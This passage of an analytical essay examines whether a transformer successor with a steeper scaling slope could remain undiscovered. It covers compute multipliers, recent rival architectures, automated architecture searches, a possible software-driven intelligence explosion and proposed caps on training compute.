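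Outsiders can't easily check whether a new architecture was part of the accumulated research. Laboratories usually keep even their training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Anthropic attributes the large improvement in its Mythos Preview model to human research but withholds the details. More training compute is another likely factor, according to that analysis. METR had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

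A major architectural change at these companies can't be ruled out because they keep their designs secret. But the secrecy isn't evidence for one, since they also keep their training text and reinforcement-learning methods secret. Models with published designs also improved greatly over these years, as Millidge's comparison of Llama 2 with Qwen3 illustrates, which is a reason to expect large gains from data and post-training at closed laboratories too.

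### Many small compute multipliers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described this unpublished work in a January 2025 essay about the Chinese company DeepSeek. He wrote that every leading laboratory regularly finds "compute multipliers", changes that give the same performance for less money. He put most of them at around 1.2-fold, some at around 2-fold, and a very few at around 10-fold. They include changes to the transformer and ways to run a model more efficiently on its chips. He guessed that the total gain was about 4-fold a year.

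Reaching that rate would take about eight 1.2-fold improvements a year, if their effects multiply. The rate is far above the 30% a year that Byrnes allows for learning algorithms since 2018. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes objects that some of Amodei's multipliers are also part of the growth in hardware or compute, so adding the categories counts them twice.

Suppose engineers rewrite a program so that the same chips perform 1.5 times as many operations per second. Measured in money, this is a 1.5-fold multiplier. But the next training run will contain 1.5 times as many operations, which an analyst who counts operations will record as more compute. Multiplying the two figures would count the same gain twice and turn 1.5-fold into 2.25-fold. The objection doesn't apply to the 6-fold estimate in the same way, since that estimate counts operations, not money. But it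 does prevent Amodei's 4-fold figure from serving as independent confirmation of a similar rate of algorithmic progress.

Small multipliers can also overlap, as the gains in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations did, so a laboratory that multiplies the results of many separate tests could overestimate its progress.

Comparing complete sets of methods avoids this problem. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that the rumored 10-fold yearly gains at AI companies come from such comparisons. In his invented example, a company trains one model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. Matching the second model with the 2025 methods would take 10²⁶ FLOP, a gain of about 3.3-fold. If the company instead used its 2026 methods with the 2025 budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match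 the result, a gain of 2.5-fold. The gains differ because some methods work better at larger scale.

The reference is only a year old, so growth in compute since then can inflate the result just a little. Davidson wants companies to publish both numbers. To isolate the effect of architecture, companies would also have to train the old and new networks on the same text and use the same post-training.

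## Could another gain as large remain undiscovered?

Researchers have tried only a small fraction of possible network designs. If the transformer beat the LSTM because the transformer's loss falls faster with compute, another design could beat the transformer in the same way. But even if such a design exists, researchers might not find it, and finding it might not improve models suddenly.

### An invented successor

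Suppose a new architecture beats the transformer by the same ratio of exponents by which the transformer beat the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the successor's exponent would be 0.093 × 0.093/0.067, or about 0.129. Suppose also that the successor and the transformer reach the same loss at 10²² FLOP. If a developer spends C on the successor, matching it takes a transformer trained with

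C × (C/10²²)^0.388.

| Compute spent on the successor | Transformer's compute for the same loss | Design that needs more compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | Successor, 87 times as much |
| 10¹⁹ | 6.9 × 10¹⁷ | Successor, 15 times as much |
| 10²¹ | 4.1 × 10²⁰ | Successor, 2.4 times as much |
| 10²² | 10²² | Neither |
| 10²³ | 2.4 × 10²³ | Transformer, 2.4 times as much |
| 10²⁴ | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | Transformer, 6 times as much |
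| 10²⁶ | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | Transformer, 36 times as much |

The successor looks like a failure when tested at 10¹⁹ FLOP, only matches the current architecture at 10²² FLOP, and shows a clear advantage at 10²³ FLOP. A developer with 10²⁵ FLOP for experiments could test a million designs at 10¹⁹ FLOP each, but only a thousand at 10²² FLOP and a hundred at 10²³ FLOP.

A researcher could instead train the successor with 10¹⁸, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP and fit a curve to the results. Its handicap would shrink from 36-fold to 15-fold to 6-fold, so the researcher could predict that it would soon overtake the transformer. The three runs together would take about a ninetieth of the compute of one run at 10²² FLOP. But each budget needs its own tuning, and few researchers would do that much work on a design that did so badly in the first test.

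The benefit would also arrive slowly. If developers adopted the successor at 10²² FLOP and then increased their compute 4.1-fold a year, matching the historical trend, it would be 1.7 times as efficient as the transformer after one year and 3 times after two. They would take six and a half years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, where the gain would be 36-fold.

### How a better design could escape notice

A better method can look worse in small tests, so Gundlach and colleagues infer that limited compute slows the discovery of such methods as well as their use.

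The search takes even more compute because success at small scale can be misleading. In an article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Developers have to use large runs to rule these out, which leaves less compute for designs that did badly at first.

James Tillman, who wrote Forethought's analysis of scale-dependent algorithms, imagines undiscovered methods as a series of pools, each containing methods that become useful at a particular level of compute. Once the largest training runs pass that level, a few laboratories can explore the pool, and more researchers join them as they get enough compute. If this is right, the pool that opens at 10²⁶ FLOP is almost unexplored, and a long search with less compute gives little information about what it contains.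 That doesn't mean it contains anything as valuable as the transformer, and nobody has measured how many methods the earlier pools contained.

### Learning from less text

Human learning suggests a much better method exists. In *The Data Black Hole at the Center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in around 200 million tokens by adulthood. Developers train frontier models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

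Larger networks learn more from each token, but Patel calculates that size alone can't close this gap. According to the Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large network would still need about a tenth as much text as a well-proportioned one to reach the same loss. He concludes that humans are on "a different scaling curve altogether."

One objection is that evolution has already done the equivalent of pre-training. Patel replies that the human genome holds only about 3 gigabytes, far too little to store a frontier model's parameters. Another objection is that people also learn from sight and sound, which would raise the total they learn from to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. But people who are blind or deaf receive much less of this information and have the same general intelligence.

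However, learning from less text doesn't necessarily take less compute. Patel estimates that the human brain has about 100 trillion synapses. If each synapse counts as one parameter, the 6ND approximation gives about 10²³ FLOP for 200 million tokens, a thousandth of a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. By this crude measure, the brain's advantage of up to a million-fold in text shrinks to a thousand-fold in compute. Even that probably overstates the brain's advantage, because the brain is active all the time, not only once per word.

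Patel suggests that the brain's efficiency may come from good training settings and objectives that evolution found, rather than from its architecture. The comparison with the brain is therefore better evidence for an undiscovered way of learning than for an undiscovered network design.

Steve Byrnes expects a new way of learning to replace language models. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he predicts that it will not depend on training data for its capabilities and will need very little compute to reach human-level general intelligence. If he is right, the gain could be far larger than the transformer's. But nobody has demonstrated such a method, and the record of language models can't confirm his forecast.

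### Why a large gain would be hard to miss

Ho doubts that there are many large gains left to find at today's budgets. If finding them were easy, he asks, "why haven't we found these innovations already?" This argument is stronger the less training compute a new design needs to overtake the transformer. A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is realistic for recent hardware, completes about 2.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week, so a hundred of them could train a new design past 10²² FLOP in a week. Large laboratories have been able to run many such experiments for years, so their failure to announce a successor is some evidence against one that overtakes the transformer at 10²² FLOP, but much weaker evidence against one that does so at 10²⁶ FLOP.

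Tillman argues that as budgets grow, a method whose advantage increases steeply with scale eventually becomes obvious. He imagines that nobody had discovered the transformer before 2026. Even a very poor version would then be perhaps 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good one, and researchers could hardly overlook it.

The same reasoning applies to the invented successor. Suppose a poor implementation cut its efficiency relative to the transformer to a tenth of what it should be. At 10²³ FLOP it would need four times as much compute as the transformer, and a laboratory might give up on it. At 10²⁶ FLOP the same implementation would be 3.6 times as efficient as the transformer. A design that overtook the transformer long ago would be hard to miss in a test at today's largest budgets, but someone would first have to risk a large run on it.

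Josephson and Tom Davidson disagree about how large the tests have to be. Josephson argues that the most valuable advances need a lot of compute to find and verify. Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few laboratories can afford the largest runs. Josephson accepts that extrapolation works but replies that "small" experiments at leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of advanced chips. The numbers for the successor support both views. Three runs of up to 10²⁰ FLOP would reveal its better slope. Those runs are cheap for a laboratory but expensive for most university groups, especially if they must also pay for tuning and for testing many designs.

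### The slopes of recent rivals

Several groups have recently compared the transformer with designs that might scale better. The evidence so far suggests that these designs offer useful gains, but none that changes the scaling slope nearly as much as the move from the LSTM to the transformer did.

The largest controlled comparison is between Olmo 3, an open transformer with about 7 billion parameters, and a hybrid network of nearly the same size. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three quarters of the transformer's attention layers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that stores its memory as a grid of numbers and can process training text in parallel. The replaced layers could attend only to nearby text. With up to 6 trillion training tokens, the hybrid reached the transformer's loss on web text with 35% fewer tokens, a gain of about 1.5-fold. It needed 49%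 fewer tokens to match the transformer on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

Merrill and colleagues also trained transformers, hybrids and fully recurrent networks at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and fitted a separate scaling law to each architecture. The exponents were statistically indistinguishable, though on the central estimates the transformer's reducible loss falls slightly faster with compute than the hybrid's (0.115 compared with 0.111). When the researchers gave all the architectures the same exponents, the hybrid had a clearly smaller penalty for limited training text (a coefficient of 83.7, compared with 94.9). The hybrid would then resemble design P in the invented example at the start, with a lower curve but the same slope.

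This result is notable because the hybrid can do things that neither of its parts can do alone. Transformers are good at finding an item in a long text but poor at tracking a value through a long series of changes, such as a variable in a program, and the recurrent network has the opposite problem. In small tests that required both skills, the hybrid stayed nearly perfect while the transformer and the recurrent network got worse. Merrill and colleagues give a theoretical argument that greater abilities of this kind should make each training token more useful without changing the exponents. A network that can solve new kinds of problems therefore won't necessarily have a steeper slope.

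*Complex KDA* (2026) also fits separate scaling laws to transformers, recurrent networks and hybrids. At small sizes, the recurrent and hybrid models lost some of their lead when all the models trained on far more text than usual, but the fitted exponents did not clearly show this. The exponents also shifted when the researchers assumed a lower irreducible loss. These studies and the nearly parallel curves of the xLSTM and the transformer give little reason to expect that replacing attention with recurrence would greatly change the slope.

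The best evidence that a steeper slope is possible comes from changes to the transformer itself. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) tried to make better use of a network's depth. In a deep transformer, the numbers passing from layer to layer tend to grow, so each later layer changes them by a smaller proportion and contributes less. They rescaled these numbers at certain points and added back the output of the earliest layers, which takes almost no extra compute. The gain over a standard transformer rose from 1.12-fold at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 1.25-fold at 10²⁰.

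The researchers raised the gain from 1.30-fold to 1.55-fold, over the same range of compute, by also making the network deeper during training. Networks tend to learn simple patterns first, so extra layers may be a poor use of compute early on. Between halfway and four-fifths of the way through training, the researchers copied a block of trained layers and then trained the copies separately.

Chen and colleagues then tested the trend beyond the range they had fitted. They trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, eight times the largest fitted budget for the growing network, and its loss was slightly better than predicted. They estimate a gain of 1.8-fold at that budget and 2.7-fold at 10²⁵ FLOP. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore raises the gain by roughly 11%, whereas it more than doubles the transformer's gain over the LSTM. At the 11% rate, reaching a 36-fold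 gain would take almost 30 orders of magnitude more compute than the test run used.

The rescaled network's improvement in slope disappeared when Chen and colleagues trained it with the settings that were best for a standard transformer, and returned when they tuned it separately. Researchers who reused the transformer's settings in earlier comparisons may therefore have missed similar gains.

Another way to add depth is to pass text through the same layers more than once, which is called looping. *SMELT* (2026), a study from Tsinghua University, ByteDance and other groups, applies looping to mixture-of-experts transformers by sending each token through the middle half of the network twice. To offset the second pass's extra computation, the researchers made the layers narrower, then added experts to restore the total number of parameters. In one model, the width fell from 1,280 to 1,056 and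 the number of experts per layer rose from 192 to 288.

This kept compute per token, total parameters and the memory needed for earlier text almost the same as in the ordinary network. Across models with up to 54 billion parameters outside their embedding tables, looping saved between 6.8% and 18% of training compute, and the loss fell faster as compute grew. Even an 18% saving is only a 1.22-fold gain. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) models the benefit of repeated passes as having an upper limit. If that is right, developers can't keep increasing the gain by adding passes.

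| Change to the transformer | Largest training budget, in FLOP | Gain in training compute | Slope compared with the ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly recurrent layers (Merrill and colleagues) | about 2 × 10²³ | about 1.5 | No clear difference |
| Rescaling and added layers (Chen and colleagues) | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 1.8 | Slightly steeper |
| Looped mixture of experts (*SMELT*) | about 2 × 10²¹ | 1.07 to 1.22 | Slightly steeper |

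A recent theory would explain why large changes in slope are rare. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) trace the exponents to general features of current models rather than to the data, as other theories do. They argue that the part of the loss due to limited training falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time because of softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. The parts due to limited width and limited depth fall in proportion to 1/width and 1/depth. With the best choice of model size and shape, reducible loss then falls with training compute C as C^(−1/6). Most changes to the architecture would alter the coefficients but not this exponent.

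Liu and Gore do not rule out networks with better exponents. They think the depth term falls as 1/depth because different layers mostly make similar corrections whose errors average out. If the layers instead carried out successive steps of one smooth calculation, the term could fall as 1/depth³. By their formulas, that would raise the compute exponent from 1/6 to 3/16, an increase of 12.5%. The hypothetical successor would need an increase of 39%. Better use of depth could therefore produce a growing gain of the kind Chen and colleagues report, but it probably couldn't repeat the jump from the LSTM to the transformer without other changes.

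### Searches run by AI systems

AI systems can test many more designs than human researchers can, which improves the chance of finding a successor if the tests measure the right thing. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that proposes an architecture, trains it, analyzes the result and uses what it has learned to choose the next one. The system ran 1,773 experiments on linear attention, a family of alternatives to ordinary attention that use less compute, and found 105 designs that the paper calls state of the art. The best design's gain over DeltaNet, an existing linear-attention design, was nearly three times that of Mamba2, another alternative to ordinary attention.

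That is good evidence that automated search can find better designs within a known family. But it doesn't show a gain over the best transformers at large compute budgets, and a higher score at one model size isn't enough to determine how fast performance improves with scale.

Many small tests can even steer a search away from designs that improve steeply with scale. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) builds on a prototype by Andrej Karpathy in which a language-model agent edits a training program, runs it for five minutes on one chip, and keeps the change only if the resulting model predicts text better. A chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would complete about 10¹⁷ FLOP in five minutes. At that budget the invented successor needs more than 80 times as much compute as the transformer to match it, so the agent would reject it.

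Developers could instead reward an agent for the slope it measures across several compute budgets. Each candidate would then take more compute to test and need separate tuning, but AI systems can do that work. Automated search therefore raises the chance of discovery mainly when it has enough compute for such tests.

### Sudden and gradual gains

A late discovery could produce a jump even if an early one would have brought gradual progress. The table shows the gain for three possible crossing points, assuming the same exponents as before and that developers discover a successor when their largest runs use 10²⁶ FLOP.

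| Budget at which the successor overtakes the transformer | Gain at 10²⁶ FLOP | Gain after three more years of 4.1-fold annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 36 | about 180 |
| 10²⁴ | 6 | about 31 |
| 10²⁶ | 1 | about 5 |

If the crossing point were at 10²² FLOP, developers would get the whole 36-fold gain in their first full-sized run. That equals two years of progress if methods are otherwise improving 6-fold a year. If the crossing point were at 10²⁶ FLOP, they would get no gain at first and about a 5-fold gain over the following three years.

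A sudden jump would therefore require a successor that has long been better than the transformer without anyone noticing. But the further compute budgets have grown past the point where the successor overtakes the transformer, the more chances researchers have had to notice it. If a successor overtakes the transformer only near the current frontier, it is easier to explain why no one has found it yet, but its benefits would arrive gradually.

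Byrnes's forecast is an exception, because the method he expects would need little compute. He thinks researchers quickly come close to the best efficiency a given approach allows. He sees mild support for this in the history of language models, which have had few large improvements apart from the transformer. He expects the same pattern after a change of approach, but faster, because experiments would also need little compute. A jump would then come from replacing the whole way of learning, and the size of today's training runs would hardly matter.

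### A software-driven intelligence explosion

In a software-driven intelligence explosion, AI systems take over AI research and improve their own algorithms and data faster and faster, without much additional hardware. Whether this could happen depends partly on how training efficiency responds to research effort. Economists and forecasters often describe this with a number r, which is how many times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is greater than 1, and existing estimates fall both above and below 1.

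Ho sees reasons to revise these estimates in both directions. Many of them assume that training efficiency has improved 3-fold a year, whereas his own guess is about 10-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Using his figure and changing nothing else would roughly double r. But the estimates also credit research effort with gains that came from larger budgets, and those gains stop when AI systems do the research on a fixed amount of hardware.

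Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) shows how much this could matter. If algorithmic progress would be half as fast with constant training compute, r would also be half as large, which could plausibly prevent an intelligence explosion. Halving r would almost cancel Ho's upward correction. The calculation is inconclusive because the true size of either correction is unknown.

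An undiscovered architecture could get around this limit. Ho considers three possibilities: methods that scale very well but look unpromising in small tests, many gains that are the same size at every scale, or a mixture of the two. He thinks all of these would be hard to find but can't rule them out, especially if the researchers are AI systems far more capable than humans. He now considers an explosion less likely than before, but still possible. He adds that the limit may not apply to better data, since AI systems might improve quickly just by building better training tasks.

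Tillman argues that if much of past progress depended on growing compute budgets, progress on fixed hardware should be slower than forecasters have assumed. But Tillman also argues that if each new level of compute makes new methods usable, past progress is a poor guide to what researchers would find at the next level. If an explosion began after budgets had reached 10³² FLOP, many useful algorithms might be available that were out of reach at 10²⁷.

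If hardware limits training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP, a hypothetical successor with a crossing point at 10²² FLOP would give a single 36-fold gain. A continuing explosion would need a series of such discoveries. AI researchers could look for them quickly, since the compute for one 10²⁶-FLOP run is enough for 10,000 tests at 10²² FLOP. But it is enough for only ten tests at 10²⁵ FLOP, so designs with much higher crossing points would stay hard to find.

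Forethought is more optimistic about the search. It argues that humans prove a more data-efficient way of learning is possible, and that companies could have AI systems look for new approaches in parallel. A learning method also tends to work far beyond the subject researchers developed it for. The transformer, for example, began as a network for text and now handles images, sound and robot control. This is a good reason to expect a new method to transfer between subjects, but it doesn't show that results from small budgets will hold at large ones.

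A new architecture could also slow down AI systems that do research, at least at first. Today's models have learned about transformers from millions of articles and programs. Nothing comparable would exist for a successor, and models still need many examples to master a new idea. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax" and expects it to slow progress without stopping it, because AI systems could write their own examples or become able to learn from fewer.

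### Caps on training compute

Whether better methods need large budgets also matters for proposals to limit the size of training runs. Tillman discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap them at 10²⁴ FLOP. Its drafters assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold each year. At that rate, a run at the cap would match a 10²⁶ FLOP run using the original methods after a little over four years, so the drafters also want to restrict research on algorithms.

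If most gains depend on scale, a cap on training compute would hold back progress for longer, and there would be less need to restrict research. Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the hypothetical successor would be at most 6 times as efficient as the transformer. A successor that overtakes the transformer only above the cap would have no use, and researchers would have trouble recognizing it.

Tillman is much less hopeful about the opposite policy of letting compute budgets grow while slowing algorithmic research. The AI 2040 scenario, for example, proposes doing this while training runs increase from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035. At 10³² FLOP, the hypothetical successor would be about 7,600 times as efficient as the transformer. Even a crude version would have a large advantage, so it would be very difficult to keep anyone from noticing it.

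Relying on a cap alone is harder to justify if progress comes from other sources. Ho thinks better data explains recent capability gains more easily than scale-dependent methods do. Josephson adds that improvements that work at any scale make it harder to choose a threshold, because developers can gain important capabilities below it. He expects hardware controls to slow the discovery of major advances but not stop progress.

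A cap on the largest run also leaves developers free to do many smaller ones. They could test thousands of designs and still find a successor whose crossing point is well below the cap. And if Byrnes is right that a method exists that needs very little compute, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP might not constrain it.
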